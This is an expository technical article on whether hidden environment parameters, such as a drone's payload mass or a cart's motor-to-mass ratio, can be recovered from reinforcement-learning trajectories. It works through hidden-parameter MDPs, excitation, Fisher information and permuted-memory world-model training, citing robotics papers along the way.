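# Recovering Hidden Environment Parameters from Reinforcement-Learning Trajectories

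## Hidden parameters, trajectories and world models

A drone can fly the same route with the same control software on two days and behave differently because it carries a heavier package on the second day. The same motor command produces less climb, and the drone sinks lower in its turns. The flight log may record positions, speeds and commands but not the package's mass. The mass then shows only in how the positions and speeds respond to the commands.

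Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn reward, call such a quantity a hidden parameter. Nobody observes it directly, and it stays constant during a run but can change between runs. Other common examples are the friction under a robot's wheels and the strength of a motor. The question is whether recorded flights alone, without payload labels, can show that one quantity, constant within each flight, differs between the two days, and how it affects the flight. Reale and Russell (2022), in *Learning and Understanding a Disentangled Feature Representation for Hidden Parameters in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this question using a simulated drone and other systems. They argued that knowing which hidden parameters affect an environment helps people develop such systems and use them appropriately.

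An earlier experiment on real hardware gives some reason for optimism. In *Model-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Flight with Suspended Payloads*, Belkhale, Li and colleagues (2020) hung payloads of 10 to 15 grams from an 80-gram quadcopter, on strings 18 or 30 centimetres long. A learned model that ignored the difference between strings failed in every trial, with the payload leaving the camera's field of view. The team then gave the model one extra number for each payload, whose value was learned during training. In later flights the quadcopter's software estimated this number from incoming data, and it settled at one value for the short string and another for the long one. However, the team knew which training flights shared a payload, information that unsorted logs lack.

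### States, trajectories and learned models

The state is what the system, or agent, observes at one moment, such as the drone's position, velocity and tilt. An action is what the agent does next, here a motor command, and the reward is a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run.

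*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) defines a Markov decision process as five items, {S, A, T, R, γ}: the possible states, the possible actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The transition function T(s'|s,a) gives the probability that the next state is s' after action a in state s. The paper also calls this function the dynamics. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier states and actions don't help predict the next state.

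The drone with an unknown package does not have this property. Its current position and velocity are not enough to predict how it will respond to a command. Its responses from a few seconds earlier help because they give evidence about the package's mass, so a model that predicts the drone's flight needs some record of the past.

A world model is a learned substitute for the transition function. The term has spread well beyond that use. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) finds it applied to video predictors and even to predictive structure inside large policies, while Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, set video generators aside and keep the term for models that infer how an environment evolves under an agent's actions. The narrow sense is the useful one here: a world model predicts the next state from the current state,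 the action and, where it has one, a memory. Reale and Russell use a recurrent neural network, which passes an internal vector from one time step to the next. Two equations describe it:

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ), with h₀ = 0

The function f makes the prediction ŝ, and g updates the memory h, which starts empty. Training adjusts both functions to reduce prediction error. Because the payload matters for prediction, training favours a memory that holds some information about the payload after a few steps.

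The memory also stores other information. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses the same pair of equations for a robot that sees through a camera, where the memory must supply the momentum of the robot's joints because a single frame cannot show it. Ordinary training puts this momentum, which changes from one step to the next, into the same vector as the payload mass, which stays constant, without marking which is which.

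A system's success at its task is also weak evidence that its world model is accurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three well-known kinds of world model (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on three simple control tasks, and found controllers that earned high reward even though the model's predictions went wrong within a few steps. When they removed the parts of TD-MPC2 trained on reward and planned with the learned dynamics alone, performance collapsed for the versions trained from images on the pendulum and cart-and-pole tasks. Anyone who wants to recover a hidden parameter from a world model therefore has to check the model's predictions first.

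### The hidden-parameter Markov decision process

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris gave the drone's situation a formal definition. Their examples are everyday ones: a batter picks up a bat of unfamiliar length, or a driver gets into an unfamiliar car. A hidden-parameter Markov decision process is the tuple

{S, A, Θ, T, R, γ, P_Θ}

Here Θ is the set of values that the hidden parameters can take, and P_Θ is a probability distribution over those values. The transition function T(s'|s,a,θ) now also depends on θ. Each task begins with a draw of one θ from P_Θ, and θ then stays fixed for every step of that task. The reward function is the same across tasks. For example, the batter always wants to hit the ball. Each θ defines one version of the environment, called a setting.

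The definition rests on two assumptions. First, given θ, the process is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the current state and action are sufficient for prediction. θ must therefore include anything relevant to prediction that the state leaves out. Second, θ does not change during the task. This makes inference much easier, because every step of a trajectory, however early, is evidence about the same unknown. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris also assume that the agent knows when a new task begins. For recorded data, this amounts to knowing where one run ends and the next starts.

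Both assumptions are stronger than those of a partially observable Markov decision process, the general model for an agent that cannot see everything. In that model, the agent's observations depend on a hidden state, which may evolve in any way, as a gusting wind does. A hidden-parameter process is the special case in which the hidden part has no dynamics. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) used this distinction in *RAPTOR*. They trained one small recurrent policy to fly quadrotors of very different builds, and kept mass, arm length, thrust curve and motor delays in a separate list of parameters, which their simulator draws once per episode. In the general partially observable model, these constants would be part of the state, and nothing in the model would guarantee that they stay constant.

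The term "context" is more confusing, because two literatures use it in nearly opposite ways. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, define a context as static information that selects one decision process from a family. Their example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age or location. Such a context can affect the rewards and the starting state as well as the dynamics, and it may be visible or hidden. In *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017), for instance, the agent observes the context before each episode, so it has nothing to recover. A hidden-parameter process is a contextual Markov decision process whose context is hidden. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, define a "contextual decision process" in which the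 context is whatever the agent bases its next action on, which may be the current observation or the whole history so far. Unlike a hidden parameter, this context is observed and changes at every step.

Later papers loosen the 2013 definition. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (Murillo-González and Liu, 2025) lets the parameter also affect the reward and change during a run, as when a ground vehicle moves from one kind of terrain to another. *Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the hidden context its own dynamics, so that it changes from step to step. Methods that rely on the parameter staying constant within a run need further work to apply to these cases.

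Whether a parameter is hidden depends on what the designers put into the state. The drone controller in *RoVerFly* (2025) takes payload mass and cable length as part of its state, so neither is hidden from it. Reale and Russell simulated a drone with an unknown payload and an unknown air temperature. To study one of these parameters at a time, they included the other in the state.

### A cart with an unknown motor and an unknown mass

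A cart on a straight track is simple enough to work through by hand. Ten times a second it receives a command u between −1 and 1, and its velocity v changes according to

v' = v + 0.1(k/m)u

The motor gain k is the force in newtons that a full command produces, and m is the cart's mass in kilograms. Force divided by mass is acceleration, and 0.1 is the time step in seconds. The state is v, the action is u, and the hidden parameters are θ = (k, m). The transition function is deterministic, since it puts all the probability on one next velocity.

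With k = 2 and m = 1, a cart that starts from rest and receives the commands 1, 1, −1 has velocities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 metres per second. Loading the cart to m = 2 halves these to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 under the same commands. To distinguish the two sequences, a model needs data from one earlier step as well as the present velocity and command.

Both assumptions hold for the cart. Given k and m, the next velocity follows from the present velocity and the command, and neither k nor m changes during a run. A cart that burned a noticeable weight of fuel would violate the second assumption.

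The two hidden parameters enter the rule only through their ratio k/m. Similarly, Eschmann and colleagues point out that their quadrotor policy needs to infer only the combinations of parameters that affect how commands turn into motion, such as the thrust-to-weight ratio.

### Three things that "recovering" can mean

In the most demanding sense, recovering a parameter means finding its value in physical units, for example that this cart accelerates at 2 metres per second squared under full command. This requires measurements whose scale can be trusted. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, hold that a model has recovered a physical law only if it states the law in fixed physical coordinates, and that predicting sensor readings accurately is not enough. One reason is that an unknown sensor gain can hide a change of physical scale. Suppose the cart's speedometer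 displays y = cv, with c unknown. The readings then obey y' = y + 0.1c(k/m)u, so a true speedometer (c = 1) on a cart with k/m = 2 produces exactly the same log as a speedometer that reads double (c = 2) on a cart with k/m = 1. More data of the same kind will not determine c, but one run past a measured distance will. *Learning What Matters* (2026), which studies robots that explore to estimate hidden parameters, similarly considers only physical quantities such as friction, because the scale of the unknowns would otherwise be arbitrary.

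In a weaker sense, recovering a parameter means finding a coordinate that varies with it. For the cart, this could be k/m, its logarithm, or −5 times its value. Each assigns a different number to each ratio, and the recorded data give no reason to prefer one. Feng and colleagues prove a result of this type for drifting contexts: if different contexts change the dynamics in distinguishable ways, and some further conditions hold, four consecutive observations determine the context "up to an invertible transformation". Such a coordinate is enough to sort runs into like and unlike, or to use as input to a controller, but it doesn't show which end of the scale corresponds to a heavier cart.

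Converting a learned coordinate into a physical value requires labels. Eschmann and colleagues flew each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors 100 times, then fitted a linear probe, a simple model that reads a known quantity from a learned representation, to predict the thrust-to-weight ratio from their policy's memory. The probe explained about 95 percent of the variance (R² = 0.949), although they had not trained the policy to output the ratio. They could fit the probe because the simulator supplied the true ratio for every quadrotor. A coordinate without labels may also reflect more than the parameter researchers think it represents. In the suspended-payload experiment, the model with the inferred number followed its path more closely than a model given the true string length in five of six conditions. Belkhale and colleagues suggest that the inferred number may have captured variation that string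 length does not, which would make it more useful for control but a less pure measure of string length.

The third meaning, which Reale and Russell aim for, is a distance between runs that reflects how differently the parameter makes the system behave. With the cart's motor at k = 2, adding one kilogram to a 1-kilogram cart reduces the velocity gained in one step of full command from 0.2 to 0.1. Adding one kilogram to a 10-kilogram cart reduces it from 0.02 to about 0.018. The added mass is the same, but the change in behaviour is more than fifty times as large for the lighter cart. A behavioural distance also treats a cart with k = 2 and m = 1 as identical to one with k = 4 and m = 2, because they move the same way under every command.

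For the cart, such distances are enough to order all the runs by k/m, but not to tell which end has the larger ratio. A coordinate alone doesn't determine the distances, because the ratio and its logarithm space the same runs differently. A distance therefore comes closest to answering the question about the two flights. It can show that they differ in some constant respect and how much that difference matters, but identifying the difference as payload and giving its mass in grams requires other information.

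### Two senses of "disentangled"

Reale and Russell call their representation disentangled because it separates information that stays constant from information that changes. For the cart, this means a memory that holds k/m and discards the present velocity. Elsewhere in machine learning, the word usually means that each underlying factor has its own coordinate, which for the cart would be one number for the motor gain and another for the mass. A memory that stores only k/m is disentangled in the first sense but not the second. Reale and Russell claim only the first sense, since they assume a single hidden parameter in each experiment and leave for future work how to estimate the number of parameters in an environment and how to tell their effects apart.

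## What a trajectory can reveal about a hidden parameter

Some runs contain no information about a hidden parameter, so no learning method can recover it from them. If the command u is 0 throughout, the cart's rule v' = v + 0.1(k/m)u reduces to v' = v, and a 1-kilogram cart coasts exactly as a 10-kilogram cart does. Nonzero commands reveal the ratio k/m, but more runs cannot separate k from m, because a cart with k = 1 and m = 1 responds to every command exactly as one with k = 2 and m = 2 does. If the speedometer is broken and the log holds only commands fixed in advance, it contains no information about k/m, whatever the commands are.

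### Excitation, sensing and equivalence

The coasting cart's trajectory lacks excitation, which is the degree to which the actions in a trajectory make a parameter's effect visible. Different commands would fix that, while the cart with the broken speedometer needs a working sensor. Neither remedy separates k from m, because only their ratio affects the motion. Towing the cart with a known force F would separate them, because the rule becomes v' = v + 0.1(ku + F)/m. A run with u = 0 then gives m, and k follows from the ratio k/m. Whether two parameters are equivalent therefore depends on the available actions and sensors.

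In practice it can be hard to tell equivalence from weak excitation. *Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a body that doesn't move when a robot pushes it. The cause might be high mass or high friction. Lifting the body can distinguish the two, because friction with the ground doesn't affect a lift. *Learning What Matters* mentions a harder case, in which a four-legged robot moves abnormally on ice and the cause could be the surface or worn actuators.

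Excitation also comes in degrees. Suppose that small random disturbances, with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres per second, affect the cart's velocity at each step. Statisticians measure how sharply the probability of the recorded data depends on a parameter by its Fisher information. For the ratio r = k/m it is

I(r) = Σₜ (0.1uₜ)² / 0.02²

No unbiased estimate of r can have a standard deviation below 1/√I(r), a limit called the Cramér–Rao bound. A hundred full-strength commands, forward or back, give a bound of 0.02. A hundred commands at a tenth of that strength give a bound of 0.2, which is too large to distinguish a cart with a ratio of 1 from one with a ratio of 1.2. It would take 10,000 of the weaker commands to match the precision of the hundred full-strength ones.

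### PokeWorld: three parameters that no picture shows

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built a simulated environment in which they could vary sensors and motions separately. In this environment, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes one object around a flat arena. Each episode has its own values for the object's mass, its drag and its contact stiffness, meaning how hard it pushes back when the finger presses into it. None of the three changes how the object looks. Its velocity v follows

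m · dv/dt = contact force − γmv + wall force

where m is the mass and γ the drag coefficient. The contact force is the stiffness times the overlap between finger and object, raised to the power 3/2.

Each parameter can be inferred from a different part of the motion. When nothing touches the object, its speed falls as e^(−γt), so a free glide reveals the drag coefficient γ regardless of mass. This holds because the simulator makes the drag force proportional to mass. If the drag force were cv instead, a glide would reveal only the ratio c/m, and drag and mass would be as hard to separate on glides as the cart's k and m. Mass determines how much a given impulse changes the object's velocity. Stiffness affects the height and duration of the force peak at contact but hardly alters the object's path.

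At every step the simulator records a small grayscale image, the finger's position and velocity, a set of touch readings, and the commanded force. The touch readings include the peak force within the step, because averaging over the step would erase the impact. The finger sometimes chases the object, sometimes strikes it and retreats, and sometimes drifts at random. The simulator also launches the object at the start of some episodes. The data therefore contain sustained pushes, impacts and free glides.

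To measure how much information the recordings contain about each parameter, Tan and colleagues trained a recurrent network to estimate it from 16 consecutive steps, using the true values as labels. The table gives the network's R² on new episodes. An R² of 1 means a perfect estimate, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The contact rows and the row for all stretches also include the commanded forces.

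| Recording given to the estimator | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact: object's path from images | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| Contact: path from images, finger motion, touch | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Contact: object's true motion, finger motion, touch | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| All stretches: path from images, finger motion, touch | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Free glides: path from images | – | 0.99 | – |

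Stiffness was hard to estimate mainly because of missing sensor data, and its score rose from −0.03 to 0.78 once finger motion and touch were available. Drag was hard to estimate when the object's motion did not reveal its effect. During contact, even the object's true position and velocity gave a score of only 0.63, while images alone gave 0.99 on free glides. Estimating mass required both suitable motion and suitable sensors. Its score fell to 0.41 without touch and finger motion, and to 0.45 with them when the data included stretches without contact.

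### The gap between the recordings and the model

A parameter that can be estimated from a recording can still be hard to recover from a world model trained on that recording. Tan and colleagues trained world models that compress each time step into a vector and learn to predict future vectors instead of future images. They froze each model and fitted a linear probe to its latent state, the vector that summarises the history. In the model that received and predicted every sensor stream, the probe scored 0.29 for mass, 0.12 for drag and 0.50 for stiffness during contact. The labelled estimator had reached 0.71, 0.41 and 0.78 from the same streams.

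Stiffness scores depended more on what a model had to predict than on what it received. A model that received touch readings but predicted only future vectors scored −0.01, while one that received only images and commands but had to predict touch scored 0.43. The second score also shows that the scores in the table are not upper limits, because the estimator without touch had not recovered stiffness at all. The difference may be due to the estimator working from the object's path, whereas the model received whole images, including the finger.

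Tan and colleagues explain the role of prediction targets through the training loss. With squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome given the latent state, so knowing a parameter lowers the loss only if the parameter shifts that average. Stiffness barely changes where the object goes next, but it does change the next force peak. Consistent with this, the stiffness score fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00 when they reduced the weight of contact moments in the touch loss from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0. Training the network directly on the true parameters raised the scores to 0.73 for mass, 0.46 for drag and 0.92 for stiffness, so the network had room for more information.

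The same thing happened with real robot-arm recordings from the RH20T dataset. The dataset has no labels for hidden parameters, so the probes targeted measured contact force instead. An untrained network that received the force signal preserved it almost intact, with an R² of 0.91 on new tasks. The R² was −0.16 after training on visual targets alone, and 0.88 after training with arm pose and force as additional targets. The choice of state variables therefore matters for Reale and Russell's method, which trains the world model to predict the recorded state. If a hidden parameter affects only unrecorded quantities, this training does not encourage the model to retain information about it.

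How well a parameter can be read from the latent state also doesn't always match how well the model's forecasts account for it. The model trained on all streams gave a weak drag readout, yet its forecast glides shortened with drag at almost exactly the true rate (a ratio of 1.04). Another model, which had extra training targets designed to make the parameters readable, gave a drag score of 0.82 on glides, but its forecast glides grew longer as drag increased. Reale and Russell's distance compares predictions rather than memories, so it depends on the parameters the model uses, whether or not it uses them correctly. PokeWorld is small, with two dimensions, three parameters and models of about five million weights, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may do better by default.

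### Choosing actions that expose a parameter

If excitation is the obstacle, someone who controls the system can collect better data. Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019), in *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, trained one policy to investigate an environment and another to perform the task. They argued that random actions may miss what is particular about an environment, and that a policy which is good at the task may be poor at revealing it. Their probing policy acts for ten steps, and a network compresses those steps into a vector. One model then predicts transitions from the state and action alone, and a second model also receives the vector. The reward for probing is

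reward = error without the vector − error with the vector

(The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but its text describes this quantity.) A probing run earns more reward the more it improves predictions of other transitions in the same environment.

Zhou and colleagues tested their probing method on a simulated hopping robot with eight varying parameters and on a robot arm, with two varying parameters, that strikes an object towards a target. The hopper's task policy scored 1,303 points with probing, 1,101 with ten random steps instead, and 1,143 when it used its own last ten steps. A policy given the true parameters scored 1,474. In the striking task, the object stopped 0.162 metres from the target with probing, 0.410 with random steps and 0.259 with recent history. Part of this advantage came from two aids that recorded logs rarely offer. The researchers put different environments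 into the same state and applied the same action, and they used knowledge of which runs shared an environment. With both aids removed, the distance in the striking task rose to 0.324 metres, which was worse than using recent history.

Sontakke and colleagues looked for actions whose outcome depends on only one parameter. Their planner applies the same sequence of actions in every training environment and is rewarded when a two-cluster model describes the resulting trajectories compactly. They reason that an outcome with fewer causes is simpler. Once an action sequence has divided the environments into two groups, the search starts again within each group, where the parameter already found is roughly constant. Without labels, a simulated three-fingered robot learned to lift blocks, which separated heavy from light, and to push objects gently, which separated spheres from cubes. It learned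 such skills with about 2.5 times less data than a planner trained on an external reward. The result is a binary code, such as heavy or light, rather than a scale. The method also can't be used on existing logs, because it has to repeat identical actions across many environments.

*Learning What Matters* uses Fisher information itself as the reward for exploration. With several parameters the information becomes a matrix. For the cart at k = 1 and m = 1, one command u contributes

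F = (0.1u/s)² × [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

where s is the standard deviation of the disturbances, and the rows and columns stand for k and m. Each eigenvalue of F gives the amount of information along one direction in parameter space. In the direction where k rises and m falls, the eigenvalue is 2(0.1u/s)², which grows with stronger commands. In the direction where both rise together it is zero for every command, and this is the equivalence from the start of the section.

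The method, called QOED, estimates the parameters from the data so far and discards directions with small eigenvalues. It then selects a set of critical parameters that have strong effects in the remaining directions and do not duplicate one another. The exploration reward is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

F_cc − F_cn F_nn⁻¹ F_nc

where c stands for the critical parameters and n for all the others. The subtraction removes information that may really belong to the others. If k is critical for the cart and m is not, the first term alone suggests that strong commands are informative about k. The subtracted term is exactly as large, so the reward is zero, which is correct as long as m is unknown. The paper's proof that the method comes close to the ideal objective excludes this case, because it requires the overlap between the two groups to be incomplete.

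In simulations of a four-legged robot, a humanoid, a wheeled vehicle and a robot hand, with 31 to 119 physical parameters each, exploration with this reward reduced the error in predicted motion by 35 percent compared with seeking information about all parameters. It reduced the error by 22 percent compared with selecting critical parameters without the subtraction. Errors in the parameter estimates were similar under all three methods, and for the four-legged robot at the lowest noise level they were within 0.1 percent of each other. For the humanoid, the method selected only 16 of 119 parameters, which accounted for about half of the prediction error. Better exploration therefore improved the estimates that matter for behaviour without recovering most physical values, so it is better suited to methods that compare behaviour than to methods that must report quantities such as mass.

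*IMPULSE* (Jin and Chou, 2026) tests whether a few deliberate pushes improve a later forecast. Its simulated T-shaped blocks look alike but differ in bounciness, friction, and the ratio of their moment of inertia (resistance to being spun) to their mass. Before each forecast, a pusher gives the block three short, off-centre pushes at random orientations and speeds. A Bayesian calculation uses the noisy tracks of the block to produce eight numbers that describe its typical response to a push and the remaining uncertainty. A predictor then forecasts how a video encoder, V-JEPA 2, will represent the scene up to one second after a new push starts. Training minimises the error in these forecasts plus an error in the block's predicted position and angle. The pushes follow a fixed procedure that is not trained with a reward.

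Jin and Chou fixed their test procedure before generating the 512 test blocks. The eight numbers lowered the one-second forecast error by 11.6 to 12.8 percent compared with the same network without them, and all eight training runs improved. There was no gain at 0.2 seconds, when the pusher had only just reached many of the blocks, but the gain was 8.8 percent at half a second. This is consistent with hidden physics mattering only after contact. One calibration push gave a gain of about 8 percent. Going from one to five pushes cut the error in the estimated inertia ratio by more than half, but five pushes improved the forecast no more than three did. The raw push measurements worked as well as the Bayesian summary, so the benefit came from the pushes rather than the Bayesian calculation. The comparison network received no push data, so the experiment doesn't show that these pushes were better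 than other actions. The Bayesian calculation also assumed the same type of contact model that the simulator used.

### When the policy hides the parameter

Most recorded data come from systems in normal operation, where a competent policy can remove a parameter's effect from the states. Suppose the cart's controller aims to gain 0.1 metres per second at every step. With k = 2 and m = 1 it settles on u = 0.5, and with m = 2 it settles on u = 1. The two velocity records are identical, but the commands differ by a factor of two, so we can still recover k/m from the ratio of velocity gain to command. The velocity falls behind the target only when the required command exceeds the motor's limit, as it does at m = 4, where the cart would need u = 2.

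Control engineers know this problem from fault detection. *Diagnosis of fault modes masked by control loops* warns that feedback loops in aircraft and industrial processes can "mask severe fault modes while compensating for typical disturbances". Compensation may also hide a change in one variable but not in another. In a helicopter experiment in *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013), a small added mass altered the pitch angle but not the elevation angle, so it would not have been detectable from a log of elevation alone.

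Even when the actions are recorded, a controller that always takes the same action in the same state can leave the hidden parameter ambiguous. Suppose the cart brakes with u = −v. With k/m = 2 and no friction, each step gives v' = v − 0.2v = 0.8v. A cart with k/m = 1 that loses a tenth of its speed to friction at each step gives v' = 0.9v − 0.1v, which is also 0.8v. From the same starting velocity, the two carts produce identical logs of velocities and commands. A full command from rest would distinguish them in one step, since the first cart would gain 0.2 in velocity and the second 0.1, but this controller always commands zero at rest.

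*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) derives the general form of this ambiguity for dynamics z' = Az + Ba + noise, where z is the state, a is the action, and the matrices A and B describe their effects on the next state. If the policy is a = Kz, the data determine only the sum A + BK, so many pairs of A and B fit equally well. Earlier that year, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proved when a model can recover the state from observations, but left open when it can recover the effects of actions. Zhang and colleagues show that recovering those effects also requires actions to vary in every direction even when the state is the same.

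A little variation satisfies the condition in principle but may not help much in practice. If the policy adds random noise of size σ to its actions, a model can have a small error δ on the recorded behaviour and an error of δ/σ² on freely varied actions, which is a hundred times larger when σ = 0.1. The proof constructs such a model but doesn't show that training usually produces one. In the team's experiments, though, models trained without action noise predicted the recorded behaviour accurately and other actions badly. When planners used models trained with little action noise, they chose action sequences that could end far from where the model had predicted. The theory covers linear dynamics and observations that reveal the full state, so it does not include a hidden parameter that changes between runs.

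Reale and Russell trained their world models on trajectories from a random policy, which avoids both compensation and this ambiguity. Random commands do not depend on the payload, so they do not offset its effect on the drone's motion. They also vary freely in each state, which lets the model separate a command's effect from motion that would have happened anyway. The policy is the same in every setting, so differences in the system's response between runs cannot come from a change in policy. But random commands do not guarantee excitation. In Zhou and colleagues' striking task, a policy given ten random steps as extra input did worse than one with no information about the environment (0.410 against 0.297 metres), perhaps because random arm movements seldom hit the object.

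Logs collected to audit how a deployed system behaves lack these advantages. The policy is usually trained for its task, may adapt to the load, and may add little or no random variation to its actions. Knowing the controller can make up for some of this. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an example in which two parameters are identifiable when the system runs without feedback, but not from data recorded under feedback with an unknown controller. They become identifiable again if the controller's gain is known and an outside signal excites the system. For a drone, such a signal could be a sudden change of destination or a gust of wind.

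The choice of which actions to log also affects what a trajectory can reveal. A drone's log may contain only the destinations it received, without the motor commands that an inner controller computed from them. If that controller compensates for a payload, the payload's effect is clearest in the motor commands, and without them flights with different payloads may look the same. In the RH20T recordings, the logged action is the position and orientation that the arm reaches next, and Tan and colleagues point out that this does not reveal the contact force.

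## Separating constant information from passing information

A trajectory with enough excitation reveals the cart's ratio k/m, but an ordinary recurrent world model does not have to store that ratio. It can store the last velocity and the last command instead. At the next step, the prediction function f compares the stored velocity with the present one to calculate how strongly the cart responded to the command, then uses the result to predict the next velocity. These predictions are accurate, but the memory changes at every step, and two memories from the same run may look unrelated. The first stage of Reale and Russell's method changes the training so that f cannot rely on such passing information.

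### The permuted-memory loss

The ordinary prediction loss averages

‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁‖₁, with ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ)

over all steps of all trajectories. The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute errors in the state variables. The memory hₜ summarises steps 0 to t − 1.

Reale and Russell add a second prediction of the same state, made with a memory from elsewhere in the same trajectory. They draw a random permutation p of the time steps and compute

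s̃ₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, h_p(t))

The full loss averages

‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁‖₁ + ‖sₜ₊₁ − s̃ₜ₊₁‖₁

Both terms use the state and action from step t, but one takes its memory from a randomly chosen step. Because p is a permutation, each memory is used once at its own step and once at a random one. A memory that works equally well at every step of its trajectory is time-invariant.

The cart example shows why this penalises passing information. With k/m = 2 and commands 1, 1, −1, the cart's velocities are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The last prediction is made at velocity 0.4 under command −1. If the memory holds the previous velocity (0.2) and command (1), f can calculate the ratio as (0.4 − 0.2)/0.1 = 2 and correctly predict 0.2. If the permutation instead supplies the memory from one step earlier, which holds velocity 0 and command 1, the same calculation gives a ratio of 4 and a predicted velocity of 0, which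 is wrong by 0.2. A memory that holds the ratio itself gives the right answer at any step, so training pushes f towards reading a stored ratio.

The added term also encourages the memory to store the hidden parameter early. In Reale and Russell's mountain-car environment, a car tries to climb out of a valley, and the hidden parameter is the strength of gravity. The car starts near the bottom, where the ground is almost level and gravity hardly affects its motion. Under ordinary training, an early memory that lacks the parameter therefore adds little to the loss at its own step. Under the permuted loss, the same memory may be used at a step on the steep part of the slope, where gravity matters more. Training therefore favours an update function that extracts the parameter from as few steps as possible.

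This cannot happen with the two earliest memories in the permutation, h₀ and h₁. The first is always empty, and the second holds one state and one action but not their outcome, so f can only make a typical prediction from them. The median minimizes absolute error, and in the mountain car it is the outcome under normal gravity, the middle of the three values (75, 100 and 125 percent of normal).

The loss also requires a change to the network. In Reale and Russell's model, an encoder processes the state and action, a recurrent layer called a gated recurrent unit updates the memory, and a decoder produces the prediction. With only this path, the present velocity would have to pass through the recurrent layer to reach the decoder, but the loss discourages the memory from carrying such information. Reale and Russell therefore add a skip connection, which carries the present state and action around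 the recurrent layer.

As an alternative, they suggest splitting the memory into two parts, one given the permuted training and the other the ordinary training. The ordinary part can then hold information that matters for prediction but doesn't last, such as a gust of wind or the momentum of a robot's joints.

### What the loss leaves open

In all four of their test cases, Reale and Russell estimated the hidden parameter more accurately from memory trained this way than from ordinary memory. They write that the constraint "essentially prohibits" storing transient information and leaves only information about the hidden parameters. The formula supports a weaker claim, for three reasons that are inferred from the formula and are not failures the paper reports.

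The memory must store some passing information for the update function g to estimate k/m. Because g does not receive the next state, it has to measure the cart's response to a command by comparing the present velocity with the previous velocity and command, which only the memory can supply. The loss encourages f not to use these stored values, but it does not remove them from the memory. The split design can store them in the ordinary part. A single memory stores them alongside k/m, so a direct comparison of two memories would also include differences in velocity and command. This is one reason to compare the predictions that two memories produce, as Reale and Russell's distance does.

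The memory can also store useless constants without increasing the loss. The cart's starting velocity is fixed for each run, so a memory that stores it passes the permutation test perfectly. Training encourages storing it only if it helps prediction, which it might in real logs. Suppose heavily loaded drones usually take off from one particular pad. The take-off position then helps predict how a drone will respond to its first commands, and the memory may store a mixture of payload and pad. This mixture would be misleading on a day when lightly loaded drones used that pad. Random actions do not prevent this, because the correlation comes from how people assign loads to pads.

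Another weakness is that a memory from a later step may already contain the state that f is supposed to predict. When p(t) is at least t + 2, the memory h_p(t) summarises a stretch of the run that includes this state, sₜ₊₁. In a long run, this applies to almost half of the permuted predictions. A large enough memory could store parts of the trajectory, and f could find the present state there and read off the next one. In a noiseless system this would not improve predictions, because the parameter alone already gives perfect ones. With random disturbances it could reduce the loss further, because the stored trajectory includes disturbances that no parameter can predict.

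This shortcut fails whenever the memory comes from an earlier step, and it is also limited because most memories are too small to hold much of a run. Drawing replacement memories only from steps up to t would be an easy precaution. Passing facts would still be penalised because they go out of date, but late memories would no longer be tested on early steps. Reale and Russell do not report a comparison of the two versions.

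### A separate encoder for recent behaviour

Another way to isolate the hidden parameter is to give it a network of its own that receives only recent data. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, added such a context encoder to DreamerV3, which trains its policy on imagined rollouts. Their system is called DALI. The encoder turns the last K observations and actions into a short vector eₜ, and trains with a forward-prediction loss, the average of

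‖oₜ₊₁ − f(oₜ, aₜ, eₜ)‖²

where o is an observation, either a list of measurements or a camera image. Some versions add a cross-modal loss, the average of

‖zₜ − Aeₜ‖² + ‖eₜ − Bzₜ‖²

Here zₜ is the part of DreamerV3's latent state that describes the current observation, and A and B are learned matrices. This term ties the context vector to the world model's representation and discourages the encoder from producing the same vector for every input.

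Neither loss includes anything like the permutation. The forward-prediction loss uses eₜ only at step t, so for the cart, an encoder that outputs the last velocity and command does as well as one that outputs k/m. The cross-modal loss may even work against separation, because it rewards a context vector for matching a description of the present moment. Röder and colleagues chose zₜ over DreamerV3's recurrent state to keep out details specific to one trajectory, but zₜ depends on the current observation and changes with it. The window ensures only that eₜ contains no information from more than K steps ago. The vector therefore describes recent behaviour without separating the constant part from the rest.

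The team tested how well the resulting policies generalise. In Ball-in-Cup, a simulated cup must catch a ball attached to it by a string, and the hidden parameters are gravity and string length. In Walker, a two-legged figure must walk, and the hidden parameters are gravity and motor strength. Training used gravity between 4.9 and 14.7 metres per second squared and strings between 0.15 and 0.45 metres long. The extrapolation tests extended these limits to 0.98 and 19.6 metres per second squared for gravity, and to 0.03 and 0.6 metres for string length.

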